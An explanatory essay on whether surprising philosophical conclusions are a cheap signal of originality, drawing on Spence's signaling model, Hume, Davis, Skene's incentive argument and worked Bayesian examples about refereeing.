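# Counterintuitive conclusions as a cheap signal of philosophical originality

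## What makes a counterintuitive conclusion a cheap signal of originality?

A counterintuitive conclusion is one that conflicts with a judgement shared by most people, or by most of the intended readers. Philosophers have defended, or found themselves committed to, many such conclusions, including that there are no mountains, that nobody acts freely, and that a surgeon ought to kill one healthy patient if her organs would save five others. Some of these conclusions rest on careful arguments, and some may be true, but readers often take the strangeness itself as a sign that the author has thought something new. The habit is old. Hume complained in *Of the infinite divisibility of our ideas of space and time* that philosophers greedily embrace whatever has the air of a paradox. Whether strangeness is good evidence of originality depends partly on how hard it is to produce, and economists have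 worked out in some detail when an observer can infer a hidden quality from a visible sign.

### Intuition

Philosophers mostly use the word "intuition" for a judgement that seems true before anyone has argued for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) gives as examples that torturing a sentient being for fun is wrong, that a square cannot have five sides, and that a person would survive having their brain transplanted into a new body. The entry leaves aside the hunches of experienced nurses, firefighters and chess players, which are also called intuitions in ordinary speech. *Moral Intuition*, a chapter in *The Blackwell Guide to Ethical Theory*, stresses that intuitions are not inferred from other beliefs. For example, someone who considers torturing a cat judges at once that it would be wrong.

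Philosophers disagree about what kind of mental state an intuition is. David Lewis held that intuitions are simply opinions. Peter van Inwagen suggested that some of them may be tendencies that draw a person towards a belief without making her accept it. George Bealer described a distinct conscious episode, the moment when a law of logic that had seemed neither true nor false suddenly seems true. An intuition can persist after the belief is gone, which counts against Lewis's view. A person who has measured the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion (two equal lines that look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends) still sees one as longer, and a person who has solved a paradox often still feels inclined to believe the proposition she rejected. A conclusion can therefore keep surprising the people who accept it, including its author.

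The word "counterintuitive" is used more broadly than the strictest accounts of intuition allow. Timothy Williamson points out that people call the denial of mountains highly counterintuitive, although on those accounts "there are mountains" is not the content of an intuition. One possible reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the complaint only means that we have extremely good grounds for believing in mountains. The broad use is convenient here because the reader is equally surprised either way. It also means that whether a claim is counterintuitive depends on the audience, since a claim that startles undergraduates may be commonplace among specialists.

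Philosophers generally think that an intuition lends some support to whatever seems true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Ethics* notes, and they use clashes with intuition as evidence against theories. A standard case is the surgeon who can save five patients by killing one healthy person for his organs. Act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that maximises well-being, appears to require the killing. Most people's sense that the killing is wrong counts against the theory, though how heavily it counts is a separate question.

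### Surprising, contrarian, novel and original

Four properties are easy to confuse. A thesis is surprising if the reader did not expect it, contrarian if it contradicts what most members of some group believe, and novel if nobody has said it before. A piece of work is original if it contributes a new argument, distinction or explanation.

The claim that there are no mountains surprises newcomers. It is also contrarian almost everywhere, though among metaphysicians who accept it, the contrarian view is that mountains exist. But the claim is no longer novel, because philosophers have already defended views that entail it. An author can still contribute something original by finding a new argument for it, but not by restating the familiar one.

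In 1963 Edmund Gettier challenged the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, and his paper was original without requiring readers to accept a strange conclusion. In his example, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. His belief is true and justified, yet it seems plain that it is not knowledge. That judgement is itself an intuition, and Gettier's contribution was to devise the case and use it against the theory.

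Novelty without originality is easier still. The thesis that knowledge is justified true belief except on Thursdays, invented for this example, is very likely new, but nobody learns anything from it. Kant had this possibility in mind when he wrote that there can be "original nonsense", and it is one reason many theorists of creativity require a creative product to have value as well as newness.

Newness also depends on a reference point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) describes a beginning student who comes up with the idea that freedom is compatible with causal determinism, and who will soon learn that philosophers have defended this view for millennia. The philosopher Margaret Boden would call the student's idea psychologically creative, since it is new to her, but not historically creative. Maria Kronfeldner, another philosopher of creativity, uses "original"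 to mean "not copied", so that Newton's calculus was original even if Leibniz developed it earlier. The student may well be original in Kronfeldner's sense, but not in the sense that matters to a reader who wants to learn something, because the idea and its defence were already available.

Academic reviewers also seem to look for originality mainly outside the conclusion. Guetzkow, Lamont and Mallard (2004), in *What Is Originality in the Humanities and the Social Sciences?*, analysed 71 interviews with people, including philosophers, who had judged applications in five fellowship competitions. Of the 217 descriptions of original work in the interviews, 31 per cent concerned the approach, which includes new questions (21 mentions) and new arguments (6). Only 4 per cent (nine mentions) concerned results. The panels were mostly reading proposals for future research, which must explain part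 of the gap, but the pattern was very similar when panelists talked about finished work. One philosopher described his own work as developing familiar positions with new emphasis and detail. The criteria for the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of research at British universities, are broadly similar. The University of Aberdeen's *REF 2021 Reviewer Guidance Panel D* (2019) defines originality as the extent to which a work makes an "important and innovative contribution" to understanding, and includes new arguments as one way to make it.

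### Costly and cheap signals

Originality in this sense is slow to check, because a reader has to know what earlier authors said and work through the argument far enough to see whether it holds. A reader can see that a conclusion is surprising from one sentence, so an editor or committee member with a pile of papers has a practical reason to treat surprise as a sign of originality. Authors also have a reason to want their work judged original. Guetzkow and colleagues found that panelists often read originality as evidence of a scholar's authenticity and integrity.

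Employers face much the same difficulty, as Spence (1973) described in *Job Market Signaling*. They cannot observe how productive applicants are before hiring them, so they must judge by the attributes they can see. Applicants cannot change some of these, such as age, but they can get more education by spending money, time and effort. Spence used the word "signal" only for attributes that applicants can change. His critical assumption is that more capable applicants need to spend less money, time or effort to acquire the signal. Otherwise, everyone offered the same wages would acquire it to the same extent, and employers would be unable to tell applicants apart.

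Spence illustrates the mechanism with an example in which some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least t of education and 1 to everyone else.

- A less productive worker will not bother to study if 1 is more than 2 − t, which means that t must be above 1.
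- A more productive worker will study if 2 − t/2 is more than 1, which means that t must be below 2.

When t is 1.5, a less productive worker who studied would end up with 0.5, so he takes the wage of 1 instead, while a more productive worker studies and ends up with 1.25. Only the more productive workers study, so the employer is correct to believe that educated workers are worth 2. This result doesn't require education to make anyone more productive.

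If education in this example instead cost everybody y/2, every worker would gain by studying to the same threshold, so all of them would study. With groups of equal size, the employer would be paying 2 for workers who are worth 1.5 on average, and he would not do so for long. Raising the threshold would not help, because at any level either all the workers would find it worth reaching or none would. A signal is cheap in this sense when those who lack the quality can give it at little more cost than those who have it. The absolute cost matters less than one might expect, since every worker in the altered example would still pay 0.75 for an education that no longer distinguishes anyone.

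Cheapness does not always make a signal worthless. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, studied messages that cost nothing at all, and imagined a company, Rayco, that must place a new employee, Sally, in either a demanding or an undemanding job. Only Sally knows her ability. If she would be bored in a job below her ability and miserable in one above it, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can simply ask her. If the demanding job is better paid and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in either case and Rayco learns nothing from the claim. There are cases in between, where a speaker wants to exaggerate a little and vague talk can still inform. But when the sender always wants the same response, as Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, puts it in notes for a course at MIT, no equilibrium of the game contains informative messages. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies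 from which no player gains by departing alone.)

Both of Sally's situations occur in philosophy. Someone who tries out a startling thought on a colleague to find out whether it survives criticism has every reason to mention its weak points, because a false impression would waste their time. Someone who wants a publication or a following would like readers to think the thesis original whether it is or not. Farrell and Rabin note that listeners ordinarily start from the literal meaning of a claim and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Readers can fairly ask the same question when they meet a startling thesis.

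### What a startling thesis costs

A startling thesis takes little effort to produce. Anyone can deny something that everybody believes ("Nobody has ever changed their mind") or apply a narrow word to everything ("Every gift is a demand"). Each of these examples took a few seconds, and a poor philosopher can produce them as quickly as a good one. Asking for something more startling doesn't help a suspicious reader, because weak and strong authors can meet that demand equally well. An employer has the same problem when raising the education requirement for a job if education costs everyone the same.

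A counterintuitive conclusion is much harder to defend well than to state. Its author has to find premises that readers would accept without already accepting the conclusion, show that the conclusion follows from them, answer the obvious counterexamples, and know the literature well enough to say which part of the argument is new. This can take months, and Spence counts time among the costs of a signal. It takes a less able philosopher longer, if she can manage it at all, so a good defence meets his condition. These are judgements about what the work involves, not measurements, but the difference is large enough for rough judgements to be adequate.

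For a long time, a startling claim in a journal tended to come with a defence. Readers could assume that the author had spent much of a year on the argument and that referees had checked it, so they could treat the claim as a sign of that work. But the claim was informative because of its defence, and it becomes an unreliable sign once authors can, with little effort, attach something that only looks like a defence. Fluent machine-written prose has made this much easier.

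A startling thesis exposes its author to ridicule, and Spence counts psychic costs among the costs of signaling. An author who expects to keep publishing also has a reputation to protect. Spence made this point about himself, half in jest, in his opening pages, where he says that a writer who will be in the "essay market" repeatedly may find it worthwhile to report accurately now so that readers believe him later. Such costs do fall more heavily on authors whose theses are bad, and to that extent a startling claim from an established philosopher may be less cheap than it looks. But they fall only if somebody eventually checks the claim, and readers who use surprise as a substitute for checking do not.

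Readers who treat surprise as a sign of originality are using it as a proxy, an easily observed substitute for something valuable that is hard to measure. The Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what it stood for once people or systems are rewarded for scoring well on it. If readers credit surprising conclusions as original, authors with nothing original to offer will produce surprising conclusions, and surprise will become a worse guide to originality.

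An invented example shows how little a thesis needs in order to make the impression:

> Every promise is a lie, because to promise is to assert a future one cannot know.

Most people would say that someone who sincerely promises to return a book on Friday, and does so, has not lied. The sixteen-word sentence contradicts them without exception and implies that nearly every reader has lied many times. It also connects promising and lying, which people usually keep well apart. Connecting ideas was among the kinds of original theory that the panelists interviewed by Guetzkow and colleagues mentioned most often. The word "because" gives the sentence the form of an argument, and the reference to the unknowable future gives it some depth.

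So far the reader knows only that the thesis is surprising and contrarian. To find out whether it is novel, someone would have to search the philosophical literature on promises. Whether it is original depends on how good the clause after the comma is, which nobody has assessed yet.

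## Does academic philosophy reward surprising conclusions?

Authors have more reason to defend surprising theses like the one about promises if readers, journals or universities reward them. Philosophers have suspected one another of seeking such rewards since at least the seventeenth century, and some now argue that their profession encourages false belief. Others complain that journals and hiring committees prefer cautious papers on narrow questions. Both complaints could be right, because those who accept papers, those who cite them and those who remember them respond to different things.

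### Hume and Descartes on paradox

Hume blamed both philosophers and their readers for the taste for paradox. He thought philosophers like paradoxes because opinions remote from what ordinary people believe seem to show that philosophy is a superior science. Their disciples enjoy being surprised and will not accept that this pleasure has no foundation. Hume called this a "mutual complaisance", in which philosophers supply strange opinions and disciples readily believe them. His clearest example was the doctrine of infinite divisibility, which holds that any stretch of space, however small, has smaller parts.

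A doctrine can flatter philosophers and still be true, so Hume had to argue against infinite divisibility separately. His argument soon led him to strange opinions of his own, which a reader could enjoy for the same reasons he had just given. He held that nobody can separate the mental image of a grain of sand into twenty smaller images, let alone a thousand. He also held that people commonly underestimate the imagination, which can form ideas as minute as anything there is.

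About a century earlier, Descartes had connected the same taste with a lack of consequences. In *A Discourse on Method*, he explained that he gave up his books to travel because he expected to find more truth in people's reasoning about their own affairs, where they suffer if they judge badly, than in a scholar's speculations in his study. He thought the scholar's conclusions have no effect on the scholar, except perhaps to feed his vanity, and that they feed it more the further they are from common sense, because it takes more ingenuity to make them seem probable.

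If Descartes was right that it takes ingenuity to defend a strange conclusion plausibly, then such a defence is a costly signal in Spence's sense, because a dull scholar could not easily produce one. But it signals the author's cleverness rather than the truth of the conclusion, since a clever person can make a false conclusion seem probable too. When people face no consequences for being wrong, nobody finds out which conclusions were false. A reader who decides that the author is clever may well be right, but may still have learned very little about the subject.

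### Davis on what makes a theory interesting

To describe what audiences respond to, the sociologist Murray Davis collected many widely circulated social theories and looked for a common element (*That's Interesting!*, 1971). He concluded that they all fit the formula "What seems to be X is in reality non-X." The audience assumes X, often without noticing, and the theorist denies it. If a theorist confirms what the audience already assumed, they answer "That's obvious", and if the theory has no bearing on anything they do, they answer "Who cares?"

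Davis sorted the theories into twelve types, each with its own version of the formula. In the type he called organization, something that seems disorderly turns out to have a structure, or the other way round. Ferdinand Tönnies, for example, claimed that the apparently endless variety of relations between people in any society falls into two main kinds. In composition, things that seem unrelated turn out to share a single element, or a single thing turns out to consist of several. Freud traced dreams, jokes, slips of the tongue and the behaviour of neurotics to the same instinctual drives, and the thesis that every promise is a lie is the same type of claim. Max Weber instead divided social rank, which had seemed to be one thing, into economic class, prestige and political power.

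According to Davis, a discipline begins when some people deny what laypeople assume. That denial eventually becomes the specialists' own assumption, so the next person to interest them has to deny it, and may end up saying what laypeople thought all along. For example, a good new argument that mountains exist would interest the metaphysicians who deny it, but its conclusion wouldn't surprise laypeople. A profession can therefore reward interesting claims without always rewarding claims that conflict with common sense.

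Davis thought that truth has very little to do with a theory's impact, and he wanted universities to teach students how to be interesting on purpose. Students would start by finding out what their audience takes for granted. If the audience is divided, an author can still invent an assumption to attack. The author says that experts are split between X and its opposite, claims that both camps share a deeper belief Y, and then denies Y. An author who overdoes this will be accused of attacking a straw man. Davis also wanted students to know their data, but an author who knows only the audience can use the technique.

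The evidence for Davis's formula is thin. Because he chose theories that were already famous, he could not show how many other theories had denied an assumption and been forgotten. He described his purpose as mainly heuristic and did not try to measure how interesting each theory was. The formula is also loose, since almost any informative claim contradicts something that somebody assumed. Davis studied only social theories, though he suspected the results would carry over to other fields. They seem plausible in philosophy, but they do not show whether journals and universities reward work for being interesting in this way.

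### Skene's argument from publication to error

Matthew Skene thinks that they do, and that the result is a great deal of false philosophy. He was a graduate student at Syracuse University, writing a dissertation in defence of common sense, when he sent his argument to the economist Bryan Caplan, who published the email as *Philosophy and Rational Irrationality*. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* Caplan had argued that people indulge in beliefs they like when mistakes cost them little. A voter almost never decides an election, for instance, so she loses almost nothing by holding a pleasant but false opinion about trade. Skene thought philosophers were worse off than voters, because their mistakes are just as cheap and the right sort of mistake helps their careers. In outline, his argument runs as follows:

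1. It is not epistemically rational (rational for someone who wants to believe the truth) to believe something just because it is interesting, original or controversial.
2. To publish regularly in philosophy, one needs to be able to say things that are interesting, original and controversial.
3. So the practice of philosophy gives people an incentive to believe such things whether or not they are true.
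4. Almost all claims that are interesting, original and controversial are false.
5. So the practice of philosophy encourages philosophers to believe and publish falsehoods.

The principle about rational belief is hard to reject, mainly because of the word "just". Some philosophers think that a theory's attractions bear on whether it is true. In a discussion on his blog, *Structural Incentives in Academic Work* (2008), Richard Chappell said that he pays attention to features such as elegance and cleverness for this reason. He could still agree with Skene that nobody should believe a theory for its charm alone.

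The claim about publishing is less secure, and Skene gave no figures for it. It also leaves open whether the argument or the conclusion has to be original. Jason Brennan, a political philosopher, points out in *Doing Philosophy Means Being Wrong, but with Style* that one way to gain status is to find exciting new arguments for what other philosophers already believe. The panelists Guetzkow and colleagues interviewed also rarely looked for originality in a result. But Skene's argument requires the conclusions themselves to be interesting, original and controversial. If journals only require a new argument, an author can satisfy them by defending something true and ordinary.

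Philosophers can also publish a thesis without coming to believe it. Brennan thinks that those who argue for surprising conclusions tend to end up believing them, though he offers this as an impression. Startling theses could also spread without anyone changing their mind, if journals and departments favoured people who already held them. In any case, the incentive that Skene describes at this stage rewards an interesting, original and controversial thesis equally whether it is true or false.

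So the argument depends on the premise that almost all such claims are false, which Skene called the "Sad Truth" and did not argue for in the email. The claims can't be false just because they are controversial. Philosophers dispute whether people could act freely in a deterministic world, so both answers are controversial, but one of them is true.

Disagreement among philosophers shows that many of them are mistaken. Brennan cites the PhilPapers survey, which found philosophers fairly evenly split on many of the field's main questions. If a third of them hold each of three incompatible positions, at least two thirds are wrong. In *Scepticism about Philosophy*, he concludes that someone who wants to gain true beliefs and avoid false ones equally has no good reason to pursue philosophy. Descartes had responded to the same disagreement by treating anything merely probable as nearly false.

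Two thirds is short of "almost all", but the proportion rises as the positions become more detailed. Brennan observes that if theism is true but the one true god is Odin, Christians and Muslims can take little comfort from having been right about theism. If there are twenty incompatible theories of a subject, at most one is true, so at least 95 per cent are false. The same arithmetic applies to twenty incompatible theories that all respect common sense, so it gives readers a reason to distrust detailed philosophical theories in general, but not to distrust surprising ones more than the rest.

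Davis's formula helps Skene more. If interesting claims deny what their audience assumes, and nearly all the audience's assumptions about a subject are true, then nearly all interesting claims about that subject are false. How often interesting claims are false therefore depends on how reliable the assumptions are. People are very reliable about whether anyone has ever kept a promise, but probably much less reliable about infinity or the nature of time, where a claim that contradicts their assumptions is more likely to be true.

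Skene thinks the specialists who referee papers hold some mistaken assumptions. His dissertation defended interactive substance dualism, the view that the mind is a non-physical thing and that it and the body affect each other. Skene regards this view as common sense, but physicalists, who have long been prominent in the philosophy of mind, regard it as a mistake. He could answer that he distrusts only claims that offend common sense. But his dissertation shows that defending common sense can be controversial too, so he would also have to show that journals reward offending it in particular.

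Most philosophers would accept much of the Sad Truth as applied to other people's theories. In *Philosophical Renegades*, Frances notes that a typical philosopher believes that those who reject common sense on some large matter are all mistaken. But he also says that these renegades are among the best philosophers, examine the evidence for years, and often have to fight their own prejudices to reach their conclusions. If so, they do not seem to have drifted towards whatever gets published, and some of them may be wrong for reasons unrelated to incentives.

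Even if almost every interesting, original and controversial claim that someone could make is false, the same may not be true of published claims, because they have been filtered. Authors abandon theses they find they cannot defend, and referees reject papers when they see a hole in the argument. Skene evidently thinks this filter works badly. In a later article, *Philosophical Error and the Economics of Belief Formation* (2015), he accuses philosophers of committing the base-rate fallacy when they evaluate arguments. His conclusion about what philosophers publish follows from his premise about what they could say only if there is some such failure.

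Skene ends the 2015 article by discussing whether it defeats itself. The claim that philosophers' incentives lead them into error is interesting and controversial, and it appeared in a philosophy journal. If it is also original, then by his own argument it is almost certainly false. This would not strictly refute it, since "almost all" leaves room for exceptions. Skene might say that his premises are good enough to make his article one of them, but anyone defending another startling thesis can say the same about theirs.

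A better answer is that the argument rests partly on research into how incentives affect academics, which people can check without trusting a philosopher's opinion of an argument. It also helps that the charge is not especially original, since Hume and Descartes had already made much of it.

### Are great philosophers bad philosophers?

Skene had studied with Michael Huemer at the University of Colorado, and in February 2020 Huemer made a related claim, which Eric Schwitzgebel summarised and answered in a blog post, *Question* (2020). Huemer claimed that great philosophers are bad philosophers, because they confidently defend bizarre conclusions with arguments whose flaws even an undergraduate could see. His examples were Socrates's arguments against Thrasymachus in Plato's *Republic*, Hume's scepticism, and Kant's acceptance that his moral principle forbids lying even to prevent a murder.

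Huemer's explanation resembles Davis's. He argues that philosophers become great by proposing ideas that later generations want to argue about, and that nobody argues for centuries about a sensible, well-supported conclusion because people agree with it and move on. He adds that the only people willing to propose bizarre ideas may be those who lack the judgement to see that the ideas are absurd.

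Even if fame favours provocative theses, the people who defend them don't necessarily reason badly. The examples of bad reasoning depend on disputed readings. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post objected that the characters in the *Republic* agree, around the start of Book II, that Socrates's arguments so far are unpersuasive, so Plato may never have meant them to settle the matter. Prospect's *Plato got virtually everything wrong* (2018) credits Plato with compelling arguments for bad ideas. If that is fair, his skill in argument may explain as much of his fame as the strangeness of his ideas does.

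Brennan was commenting on the same claim. The philosopher Kevin Vallier had defended the great philosophers as architects who build coherent systems. Brennan doubted this, because so many papers about them try to reconcile statements that seem to contradict each other, but he did not think lesser philosophers did much better. He agreed that the profession rewards clever arguments for surprising conclusions, but listed several pressures in the other direction. Philosophers share the politics of the people around them. They also tend to adopt the views of the department that trained them, so students at Harvard often become Kantians and students at Arizona something else. None of these pressures seems a reliable guide to truth, and since some encourage conformity and others discourage it, their combined effect is hard to predict.

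Schwitzgebel objected that if fame went to bad philosophers with provocative ideas, as Huemer claims, there should also have been good philosophers at the time who defended sensible views on solid grounds, and they do not seem to have existed. They would have attracted less attention than Plato, Hume or Kant, but it would be strange if they had vanished from the record. Some readers proposed Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume and Kant known as the philosopher of common sense. But Reid argued that material objects have no causal power and could not even keep their shapes without the constant intervention of immaterial souls. He admitted that this was not what ordinary people think.

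The objection is stronger for some periods than for others. Most of what Plato's contemporaries wrote is lost, so the work of a sensible rival could have been lost too, whereas a great deal of eighteenth-century philosophy survives. Schwitzgebel also restricts the claim to ambitious metaphysics, where he thinks every developed theory is bizarre, and allows that other subfields may differ. Two of Huemer's three examples, Kant on lying and Socrates on justice, come from ethics. Sensible people may also have considered the large questions of metaphysics and declined to offer a theory, in which case their absence from the record would fit Huemer's view well.

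*Greatness and Philosophy* (2016), a blog post on an earlier debate, points out that people who list the greatest philosophers are mostly recording whom philosophers today would call great, which is a measure of reputation. Huemer can accept this, since he argues that reputation and quality can differ. But reputation doesn't always go to the most provocative candidate. According to Prospect, Aristotle came first for his contribution to the subject in a poll that *The Philosophers' Magazine* ran in its early days. Schwitzgebel reports that Huemer thinks Aristotle may be somewhat better than Socrates, Hume and Kant.

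### Caution in hiring and refereeing

John Symons, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, thinks that career pressures push young philosophers away from publishing surprising conclusions. His editorial prompted *How Risk-Averse is Academic Philosophy?*, a discussion on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. In the decades before the financial crisis of 2008, Symons writes, a young philosopher in the United States could do well by finding a narrow niche in a fashionable topic and pleasing the few specialists whose approval she needed for a permanent job. He says this gradually produced "a risk-averse spirit of caution and conformism". *When are theories (not) interesting?* (2017), a short appreciation of Davis's article, makes a similar complaint that academic work in general now often seems to consist of filling gaps in the literature.

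The philosophers who replied to Symons on Daily Nous disagreed about whether his complaint was accurate. Neil Levy thought it was greatly exaggerated, since journals publish many papers that ask new questions alongside the safe ones, and philosophy seemed to him far more diverse than it had been twenty years before. Chappell thought the profession does reward narrow, cautious work, and mentioned referees who find a paper utterly uninteresting but recommend it because they can't think of an objection. This surprised another contributor, who had always told editors when a paper was boring and assumed they would take that as pretty damning.

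Brennan replied with a list of theses that, in his experience, leading venues will publish. They include the claims that employers need not pay a living wage, that people probably have a duty not to vote, and that whatever one may do for free one may also do for money. But he finds it hard to publish criticism of public reason theory, roughly the view that political power is legitimate only if reasonable citizens with different outlooks could all accept its justification. He says the theory's defenders referee the papers and vote against every one. If he is right, a paper that contradicts the public is easier to publish than one that contradicts its referees. Davis's formula leaves this out, because a referee can find an attack on her own assumptions interesting and still recommend rejection.

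A critic answered that Brennan's list describes book publishers, whose editors want to see work in print, and that journals are extremely risk-averse. A lecturer in Britain thought any narrowness was confined to the five most prestigious general journals, but admitted to being less willing, when refereeing for such journals, to approve an original paper without a watertight case. A graduate student reported having recently read many novel and even risky papers in top general journals. Another contributor on Daily Nous thought the whole discussion was mistaken about risk. This contributor said that defending something implausible is a well-known way to get attention, and that philosophers who do it still conform to the profession's habits about what to read and how to argue.

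These are the impressions of people who chose to join an online discussion, and they concern different journals, subfields and decades. Levy warned that confirmation bias affects such impressions. He also thought risk-taking would be difficult to measure, because somebody would first have to define it in a form that others could count. The most useful study would compare how often referees accept papers with startling conclusions and papers with ordinary ones when the arguments are about equally good. Both Skene's claim about publishing and Symons's claim about caution depend on the result.

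### Publication, citation and fame

Some of this disagreement may arise because people are talking about different rewards. To publish in a journal, an author has to satisfy two or three referees, any of whom can block the paper, and a startling conclusion gives them a reason to look harder for a mistake. Citations come from a much larger group of later authors, none of whom has a veto, and those who think a paper is wrong will cite it to say so. One contributor to the Daily Nous discussion said that when someone defends a controversial position, indignant colleagues reply and cite it, and the author becomes well known. Fame takes longer and involves a wider public, including people who never read the argument.

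A startling conclusion can make a paper harder to publish but more widely cited. Suppose that journals accept one in ten ordinary papers and one in twenty startling ones, and that a published ordinary paper gets 5 citations and a startling one 20. A philosopher who submits twenty ordinary papers can expect two publications and 10 citations, while twenty startling papers would bring her one publication and 20 citations. As Symons says, she would do better with ordinary papers before a tenure decision, when she needs publications. Startling papers would serve her better once she has a permanent job and wants attention. If authors submitted equal numbers of both kinds, startling papers would make up a third of publications but receive two thirds of citations. Someone who followed the debates would therefore think that philosophers favor surprising conclusions much more than someone who read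 whole journals would.

Even if surprising papers are cited often, their surprise may not be the reason. In the discussion on Chappell's blog, a commenter called Truepath argued that philosophers favour views that leave them more to write about, and that Rudolf Carnap's approach had lost ground for this reason. Carnap treated some philosophical questions as choices between frameworks, to be made on grounds of convenience, and once a philosopher has said that, there is little left to publish. Chappell disagreed, replying that philosophers have plenty of unsolved problems to work on and that anyone who could settle an old one in a paragraph would have no trouble publishing that paragraph. If Truepath is right, an unsurprising theory with many details to fill in would attract much more further work than a startling thesis that closed a subject.

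David Lewis's case shows how hard it is to tell what a philosopher's reputation rests on. Lewis defended modal realism, the view that all possible worlds are real, including some with talking donkeys. One commenter on Chappell's blog argued that the implausibility of this view had not significantly damaged Lewis's reputation, and concluded that philosophers value cleverness and originality above truth. Chappell replied that many people think Lewis was right about almost everything else. If so, his reputation may rest on his other work, and modal realism may have either added to it or just not harmed it.

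The same commenter recalled Lewis's own explanation of why university departments ignore whether a candidate's views are true. Philosophers disagree about which views are true, so if each voted for candidates who shared his opinions, they would constantly fight over appointments. They do better to set their opinions aside on condition that their colleagues do the same. A department that keeps to this agreement may well hire someone whose main thesis nearly all of its members reject, but it has no reason to prefer her to an equally able philosopher who defends something they all believe.

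## Why does rewarding surprise let weak arguments through?

If journals, departments or readers sometimes give extra credit for surprise, weak arguments can get through even when referees are expected to reject them. A referee who sometimes makes mistakes will pass a larger share of bad arguments among surprising papers than among ordinary ones, and a reward for surprise encourages authors to take advantage of this. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the problem, because nobody has measured how often philosophical referees are right. The nearest real evidence comes from psychology and economics, where researchers can repeat an experiment and see whether they get the same result.

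### Base rates

Suppose a referee passes 80 per cent of arguments for true theses and 20 per cent of arguments for false ones. Every deductive argument for a false thesis has a false premise or an invalid step, so whenever she passes such an argument, she has missed a flaw.

She first reads 1,000 papers that defend ordinary theses, half of which are true. She passes 400 of the 500 true ones and 100 of the 500 false ones, so 80 per cent of the theses she passes are true. Then she reads 1,000 papers that defend surprising theses, of which only 5 per cent are true. She passes 40 of the 50 true ones and 190 of the 950 false ones. Only about 17 per cent of the 230 surprising theses she passes are true, although she was equally careful with both sets.

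The difference comes from the base rate, which is the share of claims of a given kind that are true before anyone considers a particular argument. When a reader uses it as her starting probability for a thesis, it is called the prior. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a thesis is true once its argument has passed:

P(true | pass) = P(pass | true) × P(true) / [P(pass | true) × P(true) + P(pass | false) × P(false)]

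For the surprising thesis, this is 0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.23, or about 0.17.

A pass from this referee multiplies the odds that a thesis is true by 0.8 / 0.2, which is 4. An ordinary thesis goes from 1:1 to 4:1, and a surprising one goes from 1:19 to 4:19. The pass is evidence for the surprising thesis and more than triples its probability, but the thesis is still probably false because its probability started so low.

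A referee might look harder for mistakes when a conclusion is surprising. Suppose she becomes so strict with surprising papers that she passes only 5 per cent of the false theses, but also only 60 per cent of the true ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that a thesis is true by 12, which raises the probability that a surprising thesis is true from 5 to 39 per cent. To raise it to 80 per cent, a pass would have to multiply the odds by 76. Even if she passed 80 per cent of the true theses, she could pass only about one in a hundred of the false ones.

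Skene's premise that almost all interesting, original and controversial claims are false is a claim about a base rate. In this example, refereeing only reduces the share of false theses from 95 per cent to 83. People commit the base-rate fallacy when, for example, they hear that a test for a rare disease is fairly accurate and conclude that someone who tests positive probably has it. A philosopher who made the same mistake with the referee's verdicts would think both kinds of thesis 80 per cent likely to be true. Skene charges philosophers with this fallacy, and complains more widely in *Philosophical Error and the Economics of Belief Formation* that they place too much significance on arguments.

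A reader's earlier opinion of a conclusion still matters even though she can inspect the argument's premises for herself, which might seem to make an argument unlike a medical test. Suppose the argument is valid and she is 95 per cent sure of each of its three premises. She should then be at least 85 per cent sure of the conclusion, so if she had given it a probability of 5 per cent, her opinions conflict and she has to decide which to give up. If she always keeps the premises, she ignores her earlier confidence that the conclusion was false, which is roughly Skene's complaint, but if she always keeps that confidence, she can never learn anything surprising from an argument. The right choice depends on how reliable her first judgement was.

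A reader can roughly estimate how often she accepts false theses by reading arguments for theories that cannot all be true. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes the blogger's experience of doing this with fringe theories of ancient history. One writer traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis and another to a change in the Earth's orbit. The theories contradicted one another, yet each seemed practically proven, and the blogger concluded that he was gullible about the subject. Someone who finds five incompatible theories convincing has accepted at least four false ones. If she accepts false theories as often as true ones, finding an argument convincing should not change her opinion at all.

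Rewarding surprise makes the problem worse by leading authors to write more papers with surprising theses. Suppose that without the reward, authors submit 1,000 papers, of which 100 defend surprising theses and 900 defend ordinary ones. The original referee passes 473, of which 77 per cent defend true theses. If the reward leads authors to submit 900 surprising papers and 100 ordinary ones, she passes 257, of which only 30 per cent defend true theses.

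### Repeated tries

A determined author can also write several arguments for the same thesis and submit the one most likely to convince. Suppose he writes ten for a false thesis, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of passing. The chance that all ten would fail is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, so the chance that at least one would pass is about 89 per cent. If he can tell which one, perhaps from his colleagues' reactions to drafts, he will usually get his false thesis published.

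With ten tries, an author with a true thesis is practically certain to pass, but an author with a false one still has a 0.89 chance, so a pass is weak evidence that the thesis is true. The probability of the surprising thesis rises only from 0.05 to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.89), or about 0.056. An ordinary thesis ends up at about 0.53, compared with 0.80 when the author has one try. Even two tries reduce the surprising thesis's final probability from 0.17 to 0.12.

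The reader is misled because she does not see the arguments the author discarded. If she could see all ten, she would expect about eight convincing ones for a true thesis and about two for a false one, so she could usually tell whether the thesis was true.

Ten arguments for the same thesis are rarely independent. They may all use the same doubtful premise, so a referee who spots the problem in one would spot it in all of them. If the arguments always pass or fail together, ten tries are no more likely to succeed than one, and a surprising thesis that passes again has a 17 per cent chance of being true. If they pass or fail together half the time and are independent the other half, a false thesis passes about 55 per cent of the time and a true one 90 per cent. A surprising thesis that passes then has about an 8 per cent chance of being true.

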